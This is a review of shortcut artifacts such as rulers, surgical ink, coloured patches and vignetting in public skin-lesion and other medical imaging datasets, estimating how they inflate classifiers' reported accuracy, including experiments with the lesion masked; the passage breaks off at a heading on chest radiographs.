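# Shortcut artifacts in public medical imaging benchmarks and their effect on reported accuracy

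## What shortcut artifacts are and how the image collections were made

A shortcut artifact is a visible feature of a medical image that correlates with the diagnosis in a dataset but is not a sign of the disease. A ruler beside a mole is a simple example. *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (2020) explains that doctors who check a mole for melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, often use the ABCD rule, which stands for asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation and a diameter above 6 mm. The diameter has to be measured, and common practice is to place a ruler under the mole and take a photograph, according to *Graph clustering, variational image segmentation methods and Hough transform scale detection* (2016). Dermatology Times' *Ruler is better than eye for pigment measure* points out that judging by eye is a poor substitute because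 treatment recommendations depend on the size of the lesion.

Suppose doctors are more likely to place a ruler beside a mole that worries them. Melanomas will then be more common in photographs with a ruler than in those without one. Engineers train a classifier, a program that assigns a diagnosis to each image, by giving it thousands of photographs with their diagnoses and adjusting it until its answers match. Nothing in that procedure prevents the classifier from using the ruler, and a straight edge with tick marks is probably easier to detect than an irregular border. A classifier that raises its estimate of melanoma whenever tick marks appear can score better on these photographs than one that ignores them. In a sense the ruler is medical evidence, because doctors use it more when they are worried, but this evidence is indirect and disappears when practice changes. A patient who photographs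 a mole at home may leave the ruler out, and a clinic that measures every mole will have a ruler in every photograph.

Shortcut learning is a model's use of such a feature in place of, or alongside, signs of the disease. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined shortcuts more narrowly, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For medical images, a definition that doesn't require failure is often better, because a model can use both the lesion and the ruler and lose only a little accuracy when the ruler is removed. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, emphasized that the model exploits correlations that hold in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. They also listed other names for shortcut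 learning, including spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

### Three kinds of artifact

Some artifacts are objects that clinical routine leaves in the picture, such as rulers and surgical ink. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* that clinicians apply ink in several colours to outline an area of interest. Coloured patches, which papers also call band-aids, stickers or colour calibration charts, are discs that lie beside many benign moles in the ISIC Archive, the public skin-image repository of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that models learn to associate these patches with benign lesions, so a melanoma with a patch beside it could be mistaken for a harmless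 mole. In chest radiographs, the objects include pacemakers and drains, the tubes that empty fluid or air from around a lung. Patients with a drain have usually already been diagnosed and begun treatment, so a model that relies on drains may miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Imaging equipment also adds artifacts. The circular optics of a skin microscope often produce vignetting (dark corners or a dark circular frame around the image). Software can add an overlay, such as a small map of the instrument's position in a corner of the screen. Scanners also differ slightly in colour and brightness. Pahde and colleagues separate artifacts with a clear location, such as rulers, from those without one, such as a colour shift. Researchers can cover only artifacts with a clear location, and covering a ruler that lies across the lesion also hides part of the lesion.

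The remaining kind comes from the source collection. Hospitals differ in their patients and cameras, and in how they crop and store images. If one hospital supplies mostly images of cancers and another mostly images of harmless lesions, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospital systems almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with the pneumonia rate at each hospital, the classifier made reasonably good predictions despite having learned little about pneumonia. The kinds overlap, since the token is also an object left behind by routine practice. Similarly, vignetting comes from the optics but can identify a hospital that used a particular microscope.

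### How the collections came together

Much of the evidence on skin images comes from dermoscopy (or dermatoscopy), the inspection or photography of skin through a magnifying lens, typically with polarised light that reduces surface reflection and shows deeper structures. Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues (2024) write in *BCN20000* that the technique has improved dermatologists' accuracy. It also produces many fairly uniform close-ups, which suit machine learning.

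ISIC released the ISIC 2019 dataset, 25,331 labelled training images in eight diagnostic classes, for its 2019 challenge. Just over half of the images show nevi, or ordinary benign moles. According to figures in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022), 18% show melanomas and 13% show basal cell carcinomas. The rest belong to five rarer classes. The challenge's test set has a ninth class for lesions that fit none of the eight.

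ISIC credits three sources for these images: HAM10000, BCN20000 and MSK (a set of images from earlier ISIC challenges). HAM10000 supplied 10,015 images and BCN20000 its 12,413 labelled ones, which leaves 2,903 for MSK. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, assembled HAM10000 from 20 years of records from the Medical University of Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Comparing their breakdown with that of Hernández-Pérez and colleagues shows how much the diagnosis depends on where an image came from.

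| Source of the images | Images | Nevi | Melanomas | Melanoma share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000: Vienna, MoleMax follow-up system | 3,954 | 3,720 | 24 | 0.6% |
| HAM10000: Vienna, current database | 3,363 | 1,832 | 680 | 20% |
| HAM10000: Vienna, scanned slides | 439 | 350 | 67 | 15% |
| HAM10000: Queensland practice | 2,259 | 803 | 342 | 15% |
| BCN20000: Barcelona, labelled images | 12,413 | 4,206 | 2,857 | 23% |

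Nevi make up 94% of the MoleMax series, compared with 36% of the Queensland series, because of how the MoleMax images were selected. Vienna's dermatologists use the MoleMax system to monitor high-risk patients with many moles, and the curators took from it mainly nevi that had stayed unchanged for at least a year and a half. A classifier that could recognise images from the MoleMax camera could therefore label them all "nevus" and usually be right, without using any features of the lesions.

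A classifier may or may not be able to recognise the trace of an image's source within HAM10000. Tschandl and colleagues cropped the images to a common format, centred the lesions and corrected some colours by hand, which should weaken the trace. But they left the surrounding skin unchanged, and the Australian patients typically have severe sun damage. The differences between HAM10000 and the other sources are cruder. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning entry in the 2019 challenge. It notes that HAM10000 images are centred on the lesion and measure 600 by 450 pixels, while those from BCN20000 measure 1,024 by 1,024 and often have uncropped black borders. MSK images vary in size. Because the sources differed so much, Gessert and colleagues rescaled the images and adjusted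 their colours before training.

Outside dermatology, two collections recur in this literature. HyperKvasir holds images and videos recorded at Bærum Hospital in Norway between 2008 and 2016 during routine endoscopies, which are examinations of the digestive tract with a camera on a flexible tube. Borgli, Thambawita and colleagues, in *HyperKvasir, a comprehensive multi-class image and video dataset for gastrointestinal endoscopy*, report 10,662 labelled images in 23 classes. The classes cover diseases, landmarks and viewing positions, including views in which the endoscope bends back on itself. Some images have a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, which is the display of a position guide that helps the doctor steer.

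CheXpert is a large public collection of chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital in California. Müller and Berens used only its frontal views and trained on 100,014 images from 39,979 patients to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Reported accuracy in this field usually means one of a few measures. The invented counts below illustrate them with a simple classifier that ignores the lesion and flags an image as melanoma whenever it contains a ruler.

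| | Ruler visible: flagged | No ruler: not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Benign mole | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Specificity is the share of healthy or benign cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. For comparison, *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* gives 90% sensitivity and 59% specificity for an experienced human reader of dermoscopic images. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 85% for the ruler rule. A classifier that never flags anything would reach 90%, because nine in ten images are benign.

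Most classifiers give each image a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which to flag it. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we apply the ruler rule to random pairs of one melanoma and one benign mole, only the melanoma has a ruler in 36% of pairs (0.4 × 0.9), and the rule ranks these correctly. In another 58%, both or neither have a ruler, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65, well above chance even though the rule uses nothing about the skin.

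At a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler, the same rule would flag every mole. Sensitivity would rise to 100%, specificity would fall to zero, and the AUC would drop to 0.5.

### Why a random split hides a shortcut

Researchers usually test a classifier on images kept out of training, and they usually choose those images at random from the same collection. If the collection with the invented counts is split in half this way, each half will contain about 50 melanomas, 20 of them with rulers, and about 450 benign moles, 45 of them with rulers. A model that learns from one half to associate rulers with melanoma will therefore benefit just as much from that rule on the other half. The test is meant to detect memorisation of individual images, and it does, but it doesn't detect reliance on the artifact.

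In a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures from the same distribution could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

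Testing on images held out from the same collection remains common with ISIC 2019. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) describes a random division into 18,999 training and 6,332 validation images. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* sets aside 20% of the dataset for "independent testing". The model never trained on those images, but they come from the same hospitals, with the same practices. Withholding the test labels does not change this. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues chose BCN20000's training images by stratified random sampling and kept the remainder, along with the unclassifiable lesions, as a private test set for ISIC's challenges.

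A careful split does prevent a separate problem, in which the same lesion appears in both the training and test sets. This can happen when BCN20000 is split by image, because its 18,946 images show only 5,583 lesions. Gessert and colleagues kept all images of a lesion together when they divided ISIC 2019 for their internal tests. This stops a model from scoring well by recognising particular lesions, but not from relying on rulers. More data from the same sources would not fix that, because the new images would have the same correlation.

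Testing a model on images where the link between artifact and diagnosis differs from that in the training data can expose a shortcut. One option is an external test, which uses images from a source that supplied no training data. This is a better check than a random split, but it can still miss a shortcut or wrongly suggest one. A new clinic may also tend to measure worrying moles, in which case the ruler still helps the model predict the diagnosis. If the score falls, the patients, cameras and mix of diseases may also have changed, so the fall alone does not show that the artifact was the cause.

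### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of shortcut artifacts tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that an artifact correlates with a label in a dataset, which researchers can establish by counting, without using a model. Geirhos and colleagues call such correlations "shortcut opportunities", a useful term because a model may not use them.

To support the stronger claim that a particular model uses the artifact, researchers have to change the artifact and observe the output, or find its influence inside the network. Wegley and colleagues warn that models may link rulers with particular types of lesion. The warning is reasonable, but their work does not test it, because they mark where the artifacts are in ISIC 2019 and train no diagnostic classifier.

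The strongest claim is that the artifact raised a reported score by a known amount. A model can use an artifact without its score rising. For example, a model might score melanomas a little higher when a ruler is present, but if it would have ranked those melanomas above every benign mole anyway, its AUC stays the same. Measuring a gain requires a comparison that changes the artifact's link to the label and as little else as possible.

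That last condition is hard to meet, as an experiment on BCN20000 illustrates. About a fifth of its images have a dark frame, which Hernández-Pérez and colleagues expected to bias their models. They trained six networks on the original images and again on versions with the frame cropped away. Cropping should have lowered the scores if the frame had been inflating them, but balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across the classes) rose for all six networks, by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points. These gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Cropping also enlarges the lesion in the picture, which could help a network enough to hide the loss of a shortcut.

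## Counts of artifacts in skin-lesion datasets and their link to diagnosis

Researchers can test whether an artifact correlates with a diagnosis using only the images and their diagnoses, but someone has to go through thousands of photographs and decide, for instance, how dark a corner must be to count as vignetting. Wegley and colleagues did this for all 25,331 images in ISIC 2019. They found vignetting in 9,187 images (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and surgical ink in 621 (2.5%).

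Wegley and colleagues' annotators looked through every image for ink and vignetting. They outlined each ink mark by hand in an image editor. For vignetting, they covered the picture with a white layer and fitted a black circle to the clear area in the middle, then counted whatever stayed white as vignetted. Rulers took less manual work because ChimeraNet, a neural network that marks hairs and rulers, produced a first version, and the annotators corrected the mistakes they saw. Three reviewers then checked the ink and two checked the vignetting. The paper doesn't give the number of reviewers for the rulers, so the ruler count may be the least reliable of the three. ChimeraNet had reached a Jaccard index of 0.65 on HAM10000 images, meaning that its masks and the correct ones overlapped on 65% of the area that either covered. The index measures how well the outlines fit, not how often the network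 misses a ruler altogether.

The vignetting count depends heavily on the definition. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, removed 795 images with a "microscope lens artifact" from the same dataset before training their networks, less than a tenth of the 9,187 that Wegley and colleagues counted. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues probably meant only a pronounced black circle, whereas Wegley and colleagues included darkened corners.

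Wegley and colleagues report totals without a breakdown by diagnosis, so their counts cannot show whether artifacts correlate with diagnosis. If rulers had nothing to do with the diagnosis, about 620 of the 3,445 rulers would lie beside melanomas, since melanomas make up 18% of the dataset. The true number could be half that or three times as many. Anyone with the mask files could count the artifacts by diagnosis, because each file keeps the name of the original image and ISIC publishes the diagnoses of its training images. This would be easy for ink and vignetting but harder for rulers, because the annotators stored ruler and hair masks under a single label.

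### Rulers and melanoma

An older and much rougher count, in *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020), does report the diagnoses separately. The paper used 21,654 images from the ISIC Archive, 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign. In what they called "a very rough cursory count", Rieger, Singh and colleagues found some sort of measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. They attributed the difference to doctors wanting to show a reference for size once they have diagnosed a cancer. If that is right, doctors often add the ruler after the diagnosis, and a classifier that uses it is partly relying on a decision a doctor has already made.

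Applied to the whole download, these percentages give about 300 malignant images with a ruler and about 970 benign ones. The chance of malignancy rises from 11% to 23% when a ruler is present, but most lesions with a ruler are still benign.

Rane and colleagues calculated how seven natural artifacts correlate with the diagnoses in ISIC 2019, as background for ICON, their method for estimating which concepts a network encodes. The correlation between rulers and melanoma was r = 0.18, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two always occur together. Among the other artifacts, a red colour in the image correlated with nevi at 0.22, and camera reflections correlated with benign keratosis, a harmless growth, at 0.16. A red colour is much harder to spot as an artifact than a ruler, and many annotation projects would not look for it.

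Rane and colleagues also list 260 images with rulers, far fewer than the 3,445 that Wegley and colleagues counted, but the two counts may not cover the same images. The figure of 260 appears in the description of the full dataset, of which it is 1.0%, while Rane and colleagues examined their networks on a test split of 2,459 images. It would be 10.6% of that split, which is not far from the 13.6% that Wegley and colleagues found.

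The correlation of r = 0.18 implies that about 86% of the rulers lie beside melanomas if the 260 rulers are in the full dataset, and about 38% if they are in the test split. The lower figure seems more plausible because Pahde and colleagues, who supplied the artifact labels, list rulers in all the diagnostic classes. But their labels are incomplete. When they ranked the images without a ruler label by how strongly a network responded to them as ruler images, the top-ranked images contained rulers. Incomplete labels could explain a count as low as 1% of the full dataset, so it remains unclear which set the 260 refers to, and 260 is not a reliable estimate of how common rulers are in ISIC 2019.

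### Seven artifacts annotated by hand

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, annotated seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 images from ISIC's 2018 challenge and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. The artifacts were dark corners, hair, rulers, ink, patches, and the borders and bubbles of the gel that clinicians put between the skin and the lens. They found only modest correlations between these artifacts and diagnosis. They had reason to expect strong ones, because earlier networks had scored far above chance on images with the lesion completely hidden.

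In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) extended the labels to ISIC 2019. They trained one detector for each artifact on the 2018 annotations and used the detectors to label the larger dataset. They then compared melanomas with benign lesions, leaving out the carcinomas. The first column of numbers below gives each artifact's correlation with melanoma in their randomly drawn training and test sets, apparently from ISIC 2019. A positive number means that the artifact is more common with melanoma. The other columns show how well similar detectors performed in the 2020 study, on ISIC images and on the Atlas.

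| Artifact | Correlation with melanoma | Detector AUC, ISIC 2018 images | Detector AUC, Atlas images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Dark corners | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Ink | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Gel border | 0.00 | 0.93 | none in the Atlas |
| Hair | −0.10 to −0.11 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Patches | −0.14 to −0.15 | 0.98 | none in the Atlas |

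The correlation for rulers is close to the 0.18 that Rane and colleagues reported, which is reassuring because the two teams used different labels. The two teams also asked slightly different questions, since Rane and colleagues compared melanomas with all other lesions, including carcinomas.

The detectors' labels are not fully reliable. The ruler detector was almost perfect on images from the collection it was trained on, but its AUC fell to 0.70 on the Atlas. ISIC 2019 includes thousands of images from Barcelona, some of which may have been just as unfamiliar. Random labelling errors tend to weaken a measured correlation, so the true correlations may be somewhat larger than those in the table. Errors that differ between melanomas and benign lesions could bias the table's values in either direction.

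Ink is rare here and has almost no correlation with melanoma, although surgical markings are among the best-known suspected shortcuts in this literature. The same artifact can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) chose ISIC's 2017 and 2020 challenge data because artifacts are more common there than in other years, but they still altered the data to match the level of bias that earlier researchers had found in a proprietary classifier. They removed benign images with ink, and they duplicated malignant images with ink and varied the copies at random. They did much the same for rulers. Their experiments can therefore show how a network responds to a strong correlation, but they don't measure the correlation in the original images.

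### The coloured patch

Coloured patches are the artifact most strongly linked to diagnosis. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, downloaded 21,804 images from the ISIC Archive and found patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. If patches were unrelated to diagnosis, about 1,030 of the malignant images would have had one. Rieger and colleagues, whose download code Nauta and colleagues reused, had also reported patches in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

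To locate the patches, Rieger and colleagues used software that divides an image into regions of similar colour, then picked out the regions whose average colour differed clearly from typical white skin. Nauta and colleagues reused the resulting masks but enlarged them, because some did not cover the whole patch. Selecting regions by colour could miss a patch that resembles skin, but a few missed patches would hardly change the result, because the expected 1,030 is so far from zero.

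Researchers disagree about what the elliptical coloured discs in skin-lesion photographs are. Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts, which suggests a printed reference for correcting the camera's colours. Rieger and colleagues and Pahde and colleagues call them band-aids. Bissoto and colleagues describe patches "applied to the patient skin" without stating their purpose. They were all working from finished photographs, in which a disc's purpose is hard to see. A plain coloured sticker would fit most of the descriptions, but the discs' function remains unsettled.

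The patches most likely come from SONIC, a study of children's moles that contributed photographs to the ISIC Archive. Melanoma is very rare in children, which would explain why no malignant image has a patch. If the patches do come from SONIC, they also indicate a young patient, a particular study with its own camera and routine, and a mole that doctors photographed for research rather than because it worried them. A classifier could separate these images from the rest without using the patch.

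The origin of the patches also affects the risk to patients. Nauta and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees patches will appear only beside benign lesions in future practice. But if the patches belong to one research project, few future patients will have them. The more likely harm is that benchmark scores include thousands of easy images of a kind that clinics will rarely see.

### How many patches are in ISIC 2019

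The 46% figure comes from downloads of the ISIC Archive and can't be assumed to hold for ISIC 2019. ISIC lists HAM10000, BCN20000 and MSK as the sources of that dataset, but not SONIC. ISIC 2019 still contains some patches, which Pahde and colleagues report only in images of nevi. *Self-supervision for medical image classification* (2023) reports 12,875 nevus images in the dataset. Wegley and colleagues did not count the patches.

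Rane and colleagues list 184 images with patches, but as with their 260 rulers, this count could cover either the full dataset or only the test split. Patches appear in 0.7% of the images if it covers the full dataset and 7.5% if it covers the test split. The higher share would correspond to about 1,900 images in the full dataset.

The correlations in the table above allow another estimate. Melanomas make up about 22% of the 20,602 images that Bissoto and colleagues used in 2022. If no melanoma has a patch, a correlation between −0.14 and −0.15 implies patches in 6 to 7% of the images, or roughly 1,300 to 1,500. This is closer to the test-split reading, but it relies on a detector that may have misclassified other coloured objects as patches. A reasonable range for ISIC 2019 is therefore about 200 to 1,900 images with patches. Even 1,900 is less than a tenth of the dataset, whereas 41% of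 all the images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded had patches.

This difference is easy to overlook because researchers often call any of these collections "the ISIC dataset". We can infer little about one download from a finding about patches in another until someone has counted the patches in both.

### What a classifier could score from an artifact alone

Correlations and percentages don't translate into benchmark scores in an obvious way. A simple calculation helps. Imagine a classifier that knows only whether an image contains the artifact. Let *p* be the share of diseased images with the artifact and *q* the share of healthy ones. As with the invented ruler counts earlier, the classifier ranks a random pair correctly if only the diseased image has the artifact, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), and wrongly if only the healthy one does, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). With ties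 counted as half, this gives

AUC = 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2.

So the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference in prevalence. If the artifact is more common in healthy images, the classifier can treat it as a sign of a healthy image, and the formula uses the absolute difference. The table applies this formula to the counts above.

| Artifact and dataset | Share of malignant images | Share of benign images | AUC from the artifact alone |
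|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ISIC Archive download | 0% | 46% | 0.73 |
| Patch, ISIC 2019, estimated range | 0% | 1% to 11% | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Ruler, ISIC Archive, rough count | 13% | 5% | 0.54 |
| Ruler, ISIC 2019, if the 260 are in the test split* | 22% | 8% | 0.57 |
| Ruler, ISIC 2019, if the 260 are in the full dataset* | 5% | 0.2% | 0.52 |

*These two rows compare melanomas with all other lesions, including carcinomas.

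In the Archive download, a program that labelled a lesion benign if the image contained a coloured disc, and suspicious otherwise, would flag every cancer and clear 46% of the benign lesions, for an AUC of 0.73. Rulers predict the diagnosis much less well, as do patches in ISIC 2019. Vignetting (dark corners) may be slightly more predictive than rulers, with an AUC of about 0.57 or 0.58 if the prevalence found by Wegley and colleagues applies to the images used for the 2022 correlations.

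The difference in prevalence is a better guide here than the correlation, because the correlation also depends on how common the disease is. At the rough ruler rates of 13% and 5%, the correlation would be about 0.13 in a dataset with 18% melanomas, like ISIC 2019, but about 0.05 in ISIC's 2020 dataset, which has only 1.8% melanomas according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation*. The ruler would be equally useful for ranking images in both, with an AUC of 0.54. A small correlation in a dataset with few melanomas is therefore little reassurance that the artifact is harmless.

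### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives the most that a classifier can achieve from the presence or absence of one artifact. A network that uses several artifacts can do better, because weak cues can add up. If each artifact were as informative as the rough ruler count suggests, and independent of the others within a diagnosis, a classifier that counted them would reach an AUC of about 0.65 with five artifacts. With ten, it would reach about 0.72, close to what it could get from the patch in the Archive download. Real artifacts overlap more than this. For example, a clinic that uses rulers may also use a microscope that darkens the corners of the image, in which case the dark corners add less information to the ruler.

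Bissoto and colleagues considered two explanations in 2020 for the modest correlations they found. Networks might combine many weak correlations into a considerable bias, or the bias might come from features that are hard for people to see but easy for a machine to pick up, such as small differences in equipment or procedure. They thought the second more probable, but noted that both could be true. The correlation of 0.22 between a red colour and nevi gives the second some support, since colour was not among the seven artifacts they annotated. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect count of rulers, ink and patches would miss much of the problem.

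A yes-or-no label for an artifact also discards detail. Rane and colleagues' labels distinguish ordinary rulers from "piano-like" ones, and a particular style of ruler might identify a clinic, and so its mix of diagnoses, more precisely than the presence of a ruler does. The colour of a patch or the exact shape of a dark frame might do the same. A network given the whole image has access to these details.

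The AUC of an artifact alone does not measure how much the artifact adds to a model that also uses the lesion, and this contribution is easy to misjudge. Rieger and colleagues trained an ordinary network on their Archive download. Its AUC was 0.87 on test images without patches and 0.93 on the full test set. The gap is about what we would expect if every image with a patch ranked below every malignant one. The half of the benign images with patches would then contribute 1 and the other half 0.87, for an average of 0.935. The six-point gap could therefore be mistaken for the amount by which the patch shortcut raised the score.

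But they also trained a network without any of the images that contained patches, and it still scored much higher on the test set with patches (0.93) than on the one without (0.88), although it could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. The moles beside the patches may be easy to recognise as harmless, as Nauta and colleagues also suspected, which would fit with moles in children. Or an unfamiliar coloured disc might happen to push a network towards "benign". In either case, most of the first network's six-point gain would have occurred without the learned shortcut. That network may well have relied on patches, but comparing results on images with and without them cannot measure how much this reliance raised its score.

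### Duplicate images

Duplicate images can also inflate scores, even without artifacts. Cassidy and colleagues found duplicates in ISIC's challenge datasets. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can score well by memorizing the image. The risk is greater when researchers combine several years of challenge data, because ISIC drew these datasets from the same archive. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, for example, tested their networks on a benchmark that included 100 dermoscopic images, found some of these in their training data, and removed them from training. Splitting the data by lesion does not solve this if the copies have different lesion identifiers, so researchers have to compare the images themselves.

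## Models tested with the lesion or the whole image hidden

Counting artifacts covers only the ones someone thought to look for. To test for others, researchers hide the lesion, train a network on the rest of each image, and measure how well it predicts the diagnosis. If the AUC stays well above 0.5, something outside the lesion correlates with the diagnosis, even if nobody can identify it.

For skin lesions, this test goes back to Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They took 2,594 images from ISIC's 2018 challenge and trained networks to separate melanomas from two kinds of benign lesion, nevi and seborrhoeic keratoses. They prepared four versions of each image. The first was unchanged. In the second, they blacked out the lesion but left its outline and the surrounding skin visible. In the third, a black box hid the outline as well.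 A tight box still reveals the lesion's diameter, one of the ABCD signs, so in the fourth they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, which is at least 70% of the 299-by-299 image.

Bissoto and colleagues trained separate networks on each version of the images, tested them on images masked the same way, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The AUC was 0.863 for unchanged images, 0.773 with the lesion blacked out, 0.771 with a black box covering the lesion, and 0.711 with a larger box. Networks that received only black images scored 0.5, which is chance level.

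In slides for an ISIC workshop, Bissoto and colleagues compared the networks' AUC of 0.711 with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists. The comparison is weak because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and, unlike the networks, were not first trained on about 1,800 images from the same collection labeled with diagnoses.

Bissoto and colleagues also tested their ISIC-trained networks on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, the teaching collection, and the AUC with the enlarged box was 0.715. Duplicate images, or several photographs of one patient, could explain part of the earlier result, but memorised patients can't account for the result on the Atlas. Bissoto and colleagues suggested that the two collections may share the same bias.

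### How much the black box reveals

Part of the information may come from the black box covering the lesion. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, which gave every picture the same uninformative background. Only the lesion stands out against this background in the unmasked version, and the boxed versions should leave only a black rectangle whose size and position still vary with the lesion.

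| What remains of the lesion | ISIC, original surroundings | ISIC, uniform surroundings | Atlas, original surroundings | Atlas, uniform surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Enlarged box | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

*All networks trained on ISIC images. Values are AUCs.*

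A model reached an AUC of 0.670 on images that showed only a black rectangle on the same background every time. This happens to match the dermatologists' 0.67, so the comparison with them means little.

Enlarging the box reduces the information it gives about the lesion's size and position but doesn't remove it, because very large lesions still get a larger box and the box moves with off-centre lesions. The rectangle alone gives an AUC of 0.598 on ISIC images, nearly half the way from chance to 0.711. On the Atlas it gives 0.641, about two-thirds of the way from chance to 0.715. Lesion size and position may therefore explain most of what carried over from one collection to the other, and shared artifacts less. Size is a real sign of melanoma, but Bissoto and colleagues point out that no guideline keeps the scale comparable between photographs.

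Trivedi and Muppalla (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected to the rectangular masks because they hide the lesion's shape, which matters for diagnosis, and used masks that preserve it. However, a network can reach an AUC of 0.727 from the outline alone. Any mask drawn around a lesion gives the network some information about it.

### Artifacts that survive the masking

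With the enlarged box, the original surroundings still raised the AUC on ISIC images from 0.598 to 0.711. Bissoto and colleagues also trained their artifact detectors on images with 90% of the pixels hidden. The AUC for rulers fell only from 0.982 to 0.881, and the AUC for patches barely changed (0.982 to 0.979). It fell to 0.814 for ink and 0.807 for vignetting. Covering the lesion, even with a very large box, therefore leaves most artifacts in the image.

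These artifacts may not have produced the 0.711, since each correlates only modestly with the diagnosis. Vignetting is the most likely of the seven to have helped on the Atlas, because it was the only one that the detectors still identified reliably there with 90% of the pixels hidden (0.927). The detectors for hair, gel bubbles, rulers and ink scored between 0.50 and 0.71.

### What a normally trained network uses

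A network trained on images with the lesion covered can only learn from whatever else predicts the diagnosis. When the training images are shown in full, a network may largely ignore those other cues because the lesion is more informative. The experiments with masked training images therefore support the claim that something outside the lesion correlates with the label, but they don't show that a classifier trained on full images uses it.

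Bissoto and colleagues found some evidence that masking changes what a network learns. They chose images with obvious artifacts and found the other images that each network represented most similarly. The network trained on full images grouped lesions by various features. Those trained on boxed images relied much more on the lesion's size and position and, when the original surroundings were visible, also on artifacts such as dark corners and hair. The researchers compared only a few examples by eye, so this only suggests a difference.

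The AUCs can't be used to calculate what share of performance came from shortcuts, because the lesion and its surroundings partly carry the same information. The enlarged-box networks scored 58% of the way from chance to the full-image AUC, and the networks shown the lesion on a uniform background scored 87% of the way. Treated as shares, these figures would add up to 145%.

Hiding everything but the lesion lowered the networks' AUC by 0.048, from 0.863 to 0.815. This drop is the closest these experiments come to measuring how much the surroundings raised the ordinary score, and it is far smaller than the AUC of 0.711 without the lesion might suggest. It isn't a clean measure of shortcut artifacts, though. Rulers and hairs that lie across the lesion stay in the picture, and cutting out the lesion marks its border, which could help a network. The surroundings may also contain legitimate information.

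Researchers disagree about whether the skin around a lesion is useful for diagnosis. *CAMEO* (2026) asserts that healthy surrounding skin carries no diagnostic information, while *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists redness and surrounding pigmentation among the cues that can support a diagnosis. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues thought it unlikely that anything medically useful was left at the edges of their images, but in 2020 they allowed that the surrounding skin might provide real context. The view that surrounding skin is useful is more convincing, because skin shows age and sun damage, which are both related to the risk of melanoma. But a doctor already knows the patient's age, so a classifier that estimates it from the skin may add little even if it is medically sound.

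### Chest radiographs without lungs

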